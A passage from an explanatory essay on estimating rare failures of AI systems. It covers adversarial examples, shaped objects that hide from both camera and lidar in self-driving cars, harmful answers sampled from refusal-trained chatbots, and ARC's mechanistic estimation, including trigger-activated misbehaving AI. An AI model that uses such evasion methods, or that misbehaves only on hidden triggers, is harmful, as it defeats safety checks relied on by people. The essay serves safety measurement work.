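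An attack that could change any pixel, by amounts very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.9%. The researchers then ran an attack that could change only the numbers behind the curve, so that every result was still a picture the program could draw. The most effective of the nine strengths they tried left accuracy at 94.8%. The remaining errors, about 5% of pictures, were mostly borderline cases that people also found ambiguous. The worst-case search among pictures the program could draw raised the ordinary error rate about fourfold, while the search that could change any pixel raised it about seventyfold.

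Kindermans and Staats also tested the idea by enlarging the manifold. Adding noise to the training pictures raised accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.9% to 92.8%. Accuracy was 88.5% for pictures with four times as many pixels and the same change per pixel, and they don't expect the method to scale indefinitely. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise helped only moderately with photographs, and Sutton and colleagues found that it hardly helped at all. Real data is also scarcer and less clearly labelled than the curves. Attackers defeated earlier defences that tried to move each input back onto a learned manifold. Kindermans and Staats attribute this to the difficulty of learning the manifold well.

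In the vault, the planner can edit individual pixels of the footage only by tampering with the camera or the cable. Without tampering, it can still put a new, unusual object in front of the lens, which can produce footage very different from anything the camera has recorded before.

### Fooling a camera and a lidar together

An input that fools one sensor may also fool others, so using several sensors may not protect the owner. Szegedy and colleagues found early evidence of this when they trained two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data. They made adversarial examples for one classifier and enlarged the changes to the images to a standard deviation of 0.1. The other classifier misread 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of digits with random noise of the same size.

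Sensors of different types should be harder to fool together. Self-driving cars often combine a camera with a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a single object could go undetected by both. They optimized the shapes of everyday objects, such as a traffic cone, so that neither sensor's software would detect them. Both sensors then indicate a clear road when it isn't clear, and no rule for combining their reports can correct this false agreement, because the object appears in neither report.

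They tested each object in 100 recorded driving scenes, chosen so that the system always detected the ordinary version. The optimized objects went undetected by both sensors in 91% to 100% of scenes, depending on the object and the software, with 100% for the traffic cone and the newest software. Random dents of a similar average size hid the object in only 8% of scenes. An evolutionary search, which did not use gradients, reached 9% after trying 2,000 shapes per scene, twice as many as the gradient search tried.

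A real camera and lidar also failed to detect a small printed copy of the optimized cone at 18 of 20 positions on a model road, but missed an ordinary cone at only one. Lidar software that the cone was not designed to fool missed it at 17 positions, but also missed the ordinary cone at four. In a driving simulator, the car hit the optimized cone in all 100 runs and never hit the ordinary one. These rates apply to an attacker with full knowledge of the car's software, in favourable conditions.

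Both sensors observe the same object, so changing its shape affects both. The owner therefore could not have multiplied their miss rates for ordinary cones to estimate how likely both were to miss the optimized cone.

Later studies fooled more sensors at once and showed that an attack can sometimes succeed by fooling fewer. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, used two small objects of the same type to hide a car from the camera, lidar and radar of a real test vehicle at the same time. Fooling one sensor may be enough if the system uses a neural network to merge the sensors' data before deciding what is on the road. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes attacks on such systems through the camera alone, and Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*,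 made a car undetectable by attacking only the lidar data. Such a system can be easier to fool than a pass filter, which is fooled only when every sensor is wrong.

An attacker can also make sensors report something that isn't there. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) reports success in 85.5% of 400 digital attempts to create false objects for a camera and a lidar together. But the paper counted an attempt as successful when the lidar software detected the object, so the figure doesn't show how often both sensors agreed.

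We should be cautious about applying any of these rates to cars on the road. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' sensors, only six of which attacked the stage where the sensors are combined. Most of the 48 relied on recorded data or simulation. About a third proposed combining sensors as a defence, often without testing it. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, transferred simulated attacks to a real lidar, but they say that attacks using physical objects are hard to reproduce because researchers use different equipment and set-ups.

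### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

More than a decade after the first adversarial examples, image classifiers remain vulnerable to them. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.3% of pictures attacked by changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The 30 ImageNet classifiers averaged 73% on unaltered pictures and 47% on pictures attacked with changes of at most 4 steps.

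This protection also makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier scores 99.5%, about 6 points more than the most robust one. On ImageNet, the ten most robust classifiers trail the best ordinary one by 13 points on average. Some of the gap comes from differences in network design, but when Bunzel compared networks of identical design, the average loss was still 4 to 14 points, depending on the test. A less accurate pass filter can reject more honest plans, which raises the false share and offsets part of the protection's benefit.

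Larger models and more training data improve robustness, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2%, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. The attacks were random noise, masks, image corruptions and style changes, none of which uses the model's gradient, so the results are closer to an average error rate than to the worst case.

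## Estimating rare failures by sampling and search

How often plans fool the sensors depends on which plans we count. The rate among ordinary plans is a poor guide to the rate among plans that a gradient search would produce. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes measuring the failure rate of the searcher's own output. A red team (people or programs that look for inputs on which a system fails) normally reports the failures it found. ARC instead treats the red team as a process that turns random noise into inputs, and asks how likely that process is to produce a failure.

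For the vault, the process might start from a random plan, improve its predicted footage for 200 steps and return the result. Each random start leads to one plan, so the search defines a probability distribution over plans, and the failure rate is the share of starts that end in a false agreement. This rate already includes the effect of the search, so nobody has to estimate the ordinary rate first and then correct it for selection. A red team could easily fail 100 times even if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds on average, which matters if other people will make a million attempts.

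The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the modelled optimizer matches the real one. If the real optimizer is at most $r$ times as likely as the modelled one to produce any given plan, its failure rate is at most $r$ times as high. For example, if the modelled rate is one in a trillion and $r$ is a million, the real rate is still at most one in a million. But if the real optimizer can find a failing plan that the modelled one never produces, no such $r$ exists, and the estimate doesn't limit the real failure rate. ARC's example is an AI system that misbehaves only when it receives a particular input, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts somebody will solve. A red team that can't produce this input will estimate its contribution to the failure rate as zero.

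Adding noise to the modelled inputs widens the distribution, and in the limit the distribution covers every possible input. But it then gives realistic failures very little probability, so $r$ becomes enormous. Most of the failures it contains may be inputs that would never occur in practice.

We also need a way to recognise failures that fool all the sensors. In a simulated vault, the owner can look up where the diamond is, but in a real one, ARC hopes an imperfect detector would be enough. If the detector would catch even a skilled tamperer one time in a trillion, the owner could estimate the probability of *detectable* tampering and train the system to reduce it, without ever having seen an example. This wouldn't work if the detector has no chance of catching some kind of tampering and the planner knows which kind.

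### What clean tests can rule out

The simplest method is to draw plans from the chosen distribution and count the failures. If each plan fails with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ independent tests find no failures is $(1-p)^N$, or about $e^{-pN}$. This drops to 5% when $pN = \ln 20$, which is about 3. So after $N$ tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is about $3/N$.

Best-of-$n$ can multiply a probability by at most $n$, so the bound for the chosen plan is $3n/N$. A million clean tests limit the failure rate of a best-of-1,000 search to 0.3%. The bound reaches 100% at $n = N/3$, so a million clean tests give no assurance against a search of more than about 333,000 draws. The bound is not very loose even at that size, because if $p$ were $3/N$, the search would have a 63% chance of drawing at least one failing plan.

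A pass filter can require even more tests, because $f$ has to be small compared with $g$, the rate of honest success. In the hard version of the vault, $g$ was $10^{-11}$. To show that at most 1% of passing plans are false, the owner would need about 30 trillion tests without a false agreement.

Measuring a small probability takes more tests than bounding it. Estimating a probability $p$ with a standard error of 10% of its value requires about $100/p$ tests, or 100 billion for a one-in-a-billion event. The two methods described next can greatly reduce this number, but they can also give badly wrong estimates without any sign of error.

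### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates a rare event's original probability by drawing samples from a distribution where the event is common, then reweighting them. Suppose a plan fools the vault if it puts a photograph in front of the camera, jams the pressure plate and blocks the motion detector. An ordinary plan has an independent 1% chance of doing each, so it does all three one time in a million.

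1. We draw 1,000 plans from a new distribution, the *proposal*, in which each of the three things happens half the time.
2. We check which plans fool the sensors. One in eight should, so we find about 125.
3. We give each of these a weight, which is its probability under the base distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. Here, the weight is $(0.01/0.5)^3$, or 0.000008.
4. We add up the weights and divide by the number of draws. This gives $125 \times 0.000008 / 1{,}000$, or one in a million.

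In general, if $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of plan $x$ under the base distribution and the proposal, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat f = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

With 1,000 draws, the standard error in the example is about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 140 million draws to do as well.

Now suppose that one plan in 100,000, under both distributions, freezes the computer that collects the readings. The true failure rate is then 11 in a million. But about 99% of the time, none of our 1,000 draws will be such a plan, and we will still get an estimate of about one in a million with a standard error of 8%, which is 11 times too low. Importance sampling is unbiased, which means that its average over many runs is correct, but here that is only because a few runs give estimates that are far too high.

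*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can happen even with a single normal variable. For instance, suppose a system fails when the variable is above 4 or below −3. An engineer who knows only about the first region draws from a normal distribution centred on 4. The true failure rate is 0.14%, but the engineer will get about 0.003%, which is 44 times too low. With 10,000 draws, the estimate will appear accurate to about 2%. The engineer can't detect the mistake from the draws, because only about one in 800 billion falls below −3.

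The remedy is a proposal distribution that covers every failure region, which requires knowing where they all are. When the regions are unknown, Arief and colleagues train a classifier whose boundary encloses all of them, and estimate an upper bound on the failure probability instead. Their method assumes that anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure. That is reasonable for some driving scenarios, but plans for a vault have no obvious scale from mild to extreme.

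### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. Like importance sampling, it dates from the 1950s, according to *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015). It needs a score $s$ that measures how close a plan comes to failure, and a series of levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, of which the last is failure itself. Then

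$$P(s \ge L_K) = P(s \ge L_1)\times P(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1)\times\dots\times P(s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1}).$$

If there are six levels and each factor is 10%, the product is one in a million. For the vault, the score could be how normal the readings look after a plan has lost the diamond:

1. We draw 1,000 losing plans and keep the 100 whose readings look most normal.
2. We copy these until there are 1,000 again, and make small random changes to each copy. We undo any change that takes a plan below the current level, and some others, so that the plans stay as varied as ordinary plans above that level would be.
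3. We keep the best 100 of the new plans, and continue until the surviving plans all fool the sensors.

If this takes six rounds, the estimate is $0.1^6$. Its standard error would be about 23% if the plans in each round were independent, and plain sampling would need about 19 million draws to match that. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that the method is unbiased when the new plans are exact random draws from above the current level. Making small changes to copies only approximates such draws.

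Splitting can also miss the frozen computer, because a plan that almost freezes it leaves the readings no more normal than any other plan does, and so scores no higher. If none of the first 1,000 plans freezes the computer, the survivors will be plans that tamper with individual sensors, and small changes to them will rarely produce one that freezes the computer. The final estimate then leaves out the most likely cause of failure, and another run will probably leave it out too.

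### Tests on small transformers

To test how well such methods work on neural networks, researchers need rare events whose true probability they know. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with one, two or four layers. For each of eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings and jumbled English words, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs and counted how often each token was its top prediction. They then selected up to 256 tokens in each setting with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and gave each estimation method a budget of about 65,000 runs. Plain sampling on that budget would usually miss any given one of these tokens.

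Wu and Hilton tried two forms of importance sampling. One uses gradients to work out which input tokens favour the target on average, and makes those tokens more common in each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. They adapted the walk from a well-known method for attacking chatbots. They point out that any red-team search can become an importance sampler if someone can compute the ratio of probabilities for each input it finds.

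The random walk and the simpler method both did clearly better than plain sampling. On the four-layer model, the random walk was typically wrong by a factor of about 5, compared with about 14 for the best constant guess. The simpler method did better on the one-layer model, where it was typically wrong by a factor of 4.4. Both methods also beat two others that extrapolate from the model's internal activity.

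However, a search that finds no failures gives an estimate of zero, even if the probability is easy to work out by reasoning. For example, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen SHA-256 hash (a scrambled 256-bit summary of the input), but treating the hash as random puts the probability of that output at $2^{-256}$. The experiment was also simpler than most real problems because the input tokens were independent and each failure was a single output token.

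Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their main scoring rule is

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1,$$

where $p$ is now the true probability and $q$ the estimate. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, and the importance samplers often produced zeros for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by first adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Someone estimating an unknown risk could not do that, so the factors of 4.4 and 5 are probably better than a user would get.

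The rule also penalizes a tenfold underestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. Parulekar and Liu replaced it with one that allows estimates of zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates. They then tested a form of splitting on the same models and tokens. It searches over the *activations* near the end of the network, the numbers from which the model computes its prediction. The score is the target token's lead over the strongest other token, and a failure is any set of activations that puts the target first. The search doesn't have to find an input that produces those activations, so it avoids many of the zero estimates.

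The best method depended on how errors were scored. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, splitting did worse than one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods, which tends to overestimate. A vault owner may well prefer a method that errs on the high side.

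Splitting has its own weakness here, because it needs a formula for how the activations vary. Parulekar and Liu fitted a heavy-tailed distribution because a normal distribution did about five times worse in tuning. On hexadecimal strings, some estimates were still far too low because the fitted tails didn't match the real ones. The search can also reach activations that no input would produce.

The true probabilities are uncertain too. A one-in-a-billion token should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu found that this error was much smaller than the spread of the methods' errors, but it makes comparisons on the rarest tokens less reliable.

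### Harmful answers from larger models

A chatbot generates its words partly at random, so it can refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then comply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each question, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

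To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they used an unsafe version of each model as the proposal. They made it by adding a fixed vector to the model's activations, which makes harmful answers more common. Stronger steering made its harmful answers less like the original model's, which makes the importance weights erratic. They therefore blended the steered model's predictions with the original's, switched to the original after the first part of each answer, and searched for the settings that gave the steadiest estimates.

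The results mostly agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 samples, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of about $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. Brute force with 10,000 samples cannot check much smaller probabilities, because a one-in-10,000 answer should appear only about once. It therefore could not confirm the smallest values Angell and colleagues report, which go down to $5 \times 10^{-12}$.

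They then had another model rewrite each question 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B had a 0.02% chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 45% chance for the worst rewrite. The best-of-$n$ limit means the worst of 25 rewrites can have at most 25 times their average probability, so that average must have been at least 1.8%. The increase over the original wording was far more than 25-fold because that wording was unusually safe, and an estimate for it alone would have been badly misleading.

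*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with a form of splitting. This form of splitting uses only text written by the original model. It pauses the model while it is writing many answers at once, and groups the unfinished answers by the model's internal activity or by how harmful they are so far. It then continues about the same number from each group, copying some answers and dropping others, and adjusts their weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

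Liu and colleagues tested steering and splitting on a small story-writing model, using an opening that led to a toxic story about 12 times in a million. They ran each test 40 times, with 14,336 samples per method in each run. Steering estimated the probability as zero in 11% of runs, compared with 3–9% for splitting that started by grouping answers by internal activity. Plain sampling would do so about 84% of the time. Splitting's average estimates were closer to the reference value, but that value is based on only about 13 toxic stories, and the differences between the averages could be due to chance.

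A single run of either method was unreliable because the standard deviation of the estimates was larger than the probability being estimated. The best version of splitting was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and the version that grouped unfinished stories only by their current toxicity was less efficient. It is hard to predict from a story's first few words whether it will turn toxic, so this version often copied the wrong ones.

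Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when a method aims at only some of the failures. They set up each method to find extremely toxic stories, then reused the samples to estimate the rates at lower toxicity thresholds. At the lowest threshold, the true rate was 289 in a million. The steering method's estimate was 121 in a million, which is 58% too low, although its estimate for the original threshold had been within about 3%. Most versions of splitting stayed within about 2%. A user who knew that the threshold had changed could aim the steering method again, but would have no reason to do so for a type of failure they didn't know about.

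### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

These methods estimate the risk for a question or distribution already chosen. A deployed model will receive far more questions than anyone can test, and some will be worse than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how bad the worst one will be. For each test question, they find the probability $p$ that the model gives a harmful answer. They then use extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random quantities. Under fairly general conditions, $-\ln(-\ln p)$ for the worst of $n$ questions rises linearly with $\ln n$. They fit this line to the ten worst test questions and extend it to larger $n$.

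For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions has a $10^{-6}$ chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a $10^{-4}$ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on the straight line it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 questions and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A best-of-$n$ search for a harmful question would find the worst of $n$ questions, so this also forecasts how a random search improves as it gets longer.

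In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a model can compute without sampling. They tested 100 to 1,000 questions and fitted a straight line to the ten worst results to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test results, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the truth 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

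Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across up to 500,000 questions, which can be high even if no single question is likely to get one. In a more realistic test, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for key ingredients. Three times out of four, they correctly predicted whether any question would get a harmful answer more than half the time.

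All of these forecasts assume that later questions come from the same source as the test questions. Jones and colleagues did not test a change of source, or attackers who learn from their failures. The straight line can also stop holding if, for example, ten questions all succeed in the same way but a much larger set contains a rarer kind that works better. Similarly, when the vault gained sensors, a single action replaced coincidence as the main cause of false agreement.

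The table compares the methods. All of them also need a reliable way to recognise a failure.

| Method | What it needs | Smallest probability checked | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | About $100/p$ tests for a standard error of 10% | $10^{-9}$, to within about 48%, from 4.3 billion runs | An estimate of zero, the same as for a safe system |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Wu and Hilton) | Gradients, and the exact probability of each input | $10^{-9}$ | Zero if the search finds nothing; no sign if it finds only some kinds of failure |
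| Importance sampling with a steered model (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights, and an unsafe version that fails in the same ways | About $10^{-4}$; about $10^{-5}$ in Liu and colleagues' test | Zeros and wide variation between runs; no sign if the unsafe version misses a kind of failure |
| Splitting of unfinished answers (Liu and colleagues) | The model's activations, and an early clue to which answers will fail | About $10^{-5}$ | Zeros and wide variation between runs |
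| Splitting of activations (Parulekar and Liu) | A formula for how the activations vary | $10^{-9}$ | Estimates far too low where the formula's tails are wrong, with no sign unless the true value is known |
| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | A harm probability for each test question, and later questions from the same source | The worst question in 90,000 | Only when a later question turns out worse than the forecast |

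## Estimating rare failures without finding one

Most sampling methods have to produce a failure, or something close to one, before they can estimate how often failures happen. *Mechanistic estimation* deduces a model's average behaviour from its weights and structure instead of running it on random samples. The same kind of reasoning gives the probability that a random input produces a chosen SHA-256 hash, without finding such an input.

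The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a detector checks an AI system's outputs for catastrophes. We study the detector and find that it fires only when three conditions all hold. We then study the system and its inputs and find that the conditions are independent. If each holds on one input in a million, the detector fires with probability $(10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}$. Direct sampling would need about $10^{18}$ runs to reach this estimate. Looking for each condition separately would take about a million runs each, or 3 million in total.

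Three million runs is a bare minimum. With a million runs for each condition, we expect to see each one only once, and about three-quarters of the time we would miss at least one of the three and estimate zero. With 100 million runs for each condition, the standard error would be about 17% of the true value, and the total number of runs would still be a tiny fraction of $10^{18}$.

This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If one input in a billion makes all three hold at once, the detector fires a billion times as often as we estimated. Measuring each condition separately can't rule this out, just as testing the vault's sensors separately couldn't reveal the frozen computer, so the evidence for independence has to come from the structure.

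ARC doesn't expect people to find this structure by reading a network. It imagines an algorithm that would calculate the estimate from an explanation in a formal language. The explanation might be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself.

### Following a distribution through a network

Few networks divide neatly into three conditions. In its work on tail risk, the Alignment Research Center describes a more general approach, which follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network one layer at a time:

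1. We start with a normal (Gaussian) distribution over inputs, described by the mean of each number and the covariance of each pair.
2. We calculate the means and covariances of the numbers that come out of the first layer.
3. We pretend that these numbers are also normally distributed, with the means and covariances we just calculated, and repeat the calculation for the next layer.
4. At the last layer, we read off the probability that the detector fires.

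The normal approximation in step 3 is never exact. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If its input is a standard normal variable, its output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is negative 25% of the time, but a ReLU's output is never negative. This error often shrinks in the next layer because each neuron there adds up many such outputs, and a sum of many independent terms is close to normal.

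The normal approximation's relative error shrinks much less in the tails. Suppose a neuron adds up 256 ReLU outputs with equal weights, and the ReLUs' inputs are independent. The sum exceeds its mean by five standard deviations about 1.56 times in a million, but the normal approximation gives 0.29 in a million.

*Cumulant propagation* reduces this error by keeping more information about each distribution. Cumulants are a series of numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones measure how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher ones describe how far a distribution is from normal. In the example with 256 outputs, a standard correction using the third cumulant raises the estimate from 0.29 to 0.90 in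 a million, and adding the fourth raises it to 1.38 in a million.

### A calculation done twice

Layer-by-layer methods can still give very inaccurate estimates, because they discard information about how the network calculated each number. The Alignment Research Center shows this with a two-layer network. Let $h$ be a complicated function that outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, with no visible pattern. The first layer calculates $h(x)$ and passes on both $x$ and the result. The second layer calculates $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two results agree.

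The two results always agree, so the true probability of a 1 is 1. But $h$ is too complicated for the method to detect any relation between $x$ and $h(x)$. After the first layer, it treats the stored result as a coin toss unrelated to $x$. In the second layer, it treats the new result as another coin toss. Two coin tosses match half the time, so it estimates the probability as 0.5.

This error can make a set of sensors look much safer than it is. Suppose a network simulates the vault. One layer computes whether a plan fools the camera, and a later layer computes whether it fools the pressure plate. Each sensor is fooled exactly when the plan meets the same complicated condition, which one plan in 1,000 does. The true probability that a plan fools both sensors is therefore one in 1,000. A method that loses track of the condition between layers will treat the two failures as independent and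 multiply their probabilities, giving an estimate of one in a million.

In the example with $h$, the remedy is to notice that both layers do the same calculation and to treat $h(x)$ as a single coin toss. ARC concludes that an estimator has to model all the layers together, but this creates a new difficulty. If the estimator's distribution includes sets of activations that no input produces, a network that checks its own consistency will seem to fail checks that it always passes. If the distribution includes only sets that some input produces, the estimator can't give a failure a nonzero probability without, in effect, finding an input that causes it.

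That second restriction would rule out some sensible estimates. Suppose a function has $N$ possible inputs. There is a 50% chance that it outputs 1 on exactly one of them and a 50% chance that it never outputs 1, and it is very hard to tell which. A sensible estimate of the probability of a 1 is $1/(2N)$, but the estimate would usually have to be zero if the estimator were restricted to possible sets of activations. ARC suggests working with summary properties, such as averages of products of activations, which do not have to match any actual distribution.

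### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC adopted the *matching sampling principle* as a standard for judging mechanistic estimators. The principle is a conjecture that, for any network, a mechanistic estimator given a suitable explanation of that network can do at least as well as random sampling with a similar amount of computation.

To put this in symbols, let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a network with parameters $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a random "context" that sets which question we ask about the network. The principle holds that each type of network has an estimator $G$, and that every $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$, at most a constant factor longer than $\theta$ itself, such that for every $\varepsilon > 0$

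$$E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error of an estimate from $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. The estimator must be mechanistic, and it may take as long as those samples would, up to a constant factor. The context is needed because $\pi$ could simply contain the answer if there were only one question.

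"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the Alignment Research Center illustrates it with an example. Suppose an explanation gives no reason to expect any output except 0, but we test 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average output. A mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^n$, because it doesn't assume that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones.

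ARC argues that such a cautious estimator could compete with sampling because any departure from the expected average has either a structural cause, which the explanation can describe, or a cause that the estimator can check directly. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits should output 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect this. If the cause is that several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, the explanation can describe that reuse. If only ten of the bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give a 1, the estimator can try all 1,024.

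However, an estimator can match the accuracy of sampling and still be useless for the rare failures that sampling would miss. If a failure has probability $p$, estimating it from $N$ samples gives an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/N$. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of $p^2$, which is no larger than this whenever $p$ is at most $1/(N+1)$. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

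ARC also conjectured that mechanistic estimators can always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is true for several problems, including estimating the fraction of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which shows that the conjecture is false in general. The original principle, which only requires mechanistic estimators to match sampling, remains open.

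### Networks chosen for bad luck

The principle also has to cover networks that someone selected. Suppose a network has 10,000 possible inputs and outputs 0 or 1 on each as if by coin toss. If we can't run it, our best estimate of its average output is 50%, with a typical error of half a percentage point. If someone generates a million such networks and keeps the one with the highest average, that average will be about 52.4%, but nothing in the network's structure explains why it is above 50%.

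With 2,000 random tests, sampling would typically be off by about 1.1 percentage points. A mechanistic estimator that treated the network as an ordinary random draw could check 2,000 inputs and assume 50% for the rest, but it would do worse than sampling, with an error of about 1.9 points. If it accounted for the network being the highest of a million, it could estimate 52.4% without running the network.

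The estimator therefore needs to know how the network was chosen. In ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle, a second algorithm follows training and writes the explanation as it goes, using about as much computation as training does. If training picked an unlucky network, no short proof of this exists, so the second algorithm can only report it, and the estimator has to accept the report without verifying it. An estimator that verified the explanation would need far more time, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and ARC doubts that this would be practical.

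The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also uses selection to answer an objection from complexity theory. Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard, so it is probably infeasible in general. ARC accepts this but doesn't think AI safety requires a general solution.

Its example is an AI system that misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_3$ is false, or $x_4$ is true", and the input must satisfy all of them. Researchers widely believe that even roughly counting the satisfying inputs is infeasible in the worst case. But a random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so a natural estimate for a formula with $C$ clauses is $(7/8)^C$. For one formula with three clauses and five variables, this gives 67%, while the true figure is 62.5%. For 100 clauses, it gives about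 1.6 in a million.

For a formula picked at random, this estimate is right on average. It could be far too low if training picked the formula because many inputs satisfy it. But in that case, training was an efficient process that had the information needed to pick the formula, and a parallel process could collect the same information for the estimator. So ARC aims for estimates that use all the information training used, and hopes they will be good enough to reveal a system that misbehaves deliberately. This argument avoids the hardness results, but it doesn't show how to build the parallel process.

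### Wide random networks

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of $n$ numbers by a matrix of random weights, and each hidden layer then applies a function such as ReLU to every number in the result. The number $n$ is the network's *width*. The task is to estimate a given network's average outputs over random normal inputs from its weights.

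The method is cumulant propagation, which provably beats sampling on wide enough networks. For fixed depth and a small enough error $\varepsilon$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, while the best cumulant propagation algorithm takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, making it about $n$ times faster. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, but the experiments used ReLU and gave the expected results.

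For networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. The gain was around 10- to 100-fold, and sometimes more, compared with around 1,000-fold for two hidden layers. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The algorithms' error grows quickly with depth, while the error of sampling doesn't grow.

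These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In practice, the algorithms often ran slower than sampling because the researchers had not optimized the code for the hardware.

The successful versions of the method calculate each neuron's variance more accurately than the covariances between neurons, because a neuron's variance stays large however wide the network is. When Wu and colleagues removed this refinement and one other, the error no longer shrank as networks got wider.

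One test of cumulant propagation on rare events used a four-layer network whose last step was changed to output 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. Cumulant propagation used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, sampling does worse than a guess of zero for any probability below one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation still had a typical error of under 30% at probabilities of about one in 570,000. Sampling would need about 6.3 million runs to match that, or 1,100 times as much computation. Cumulant propagation beat every alternative tested down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million.

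### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

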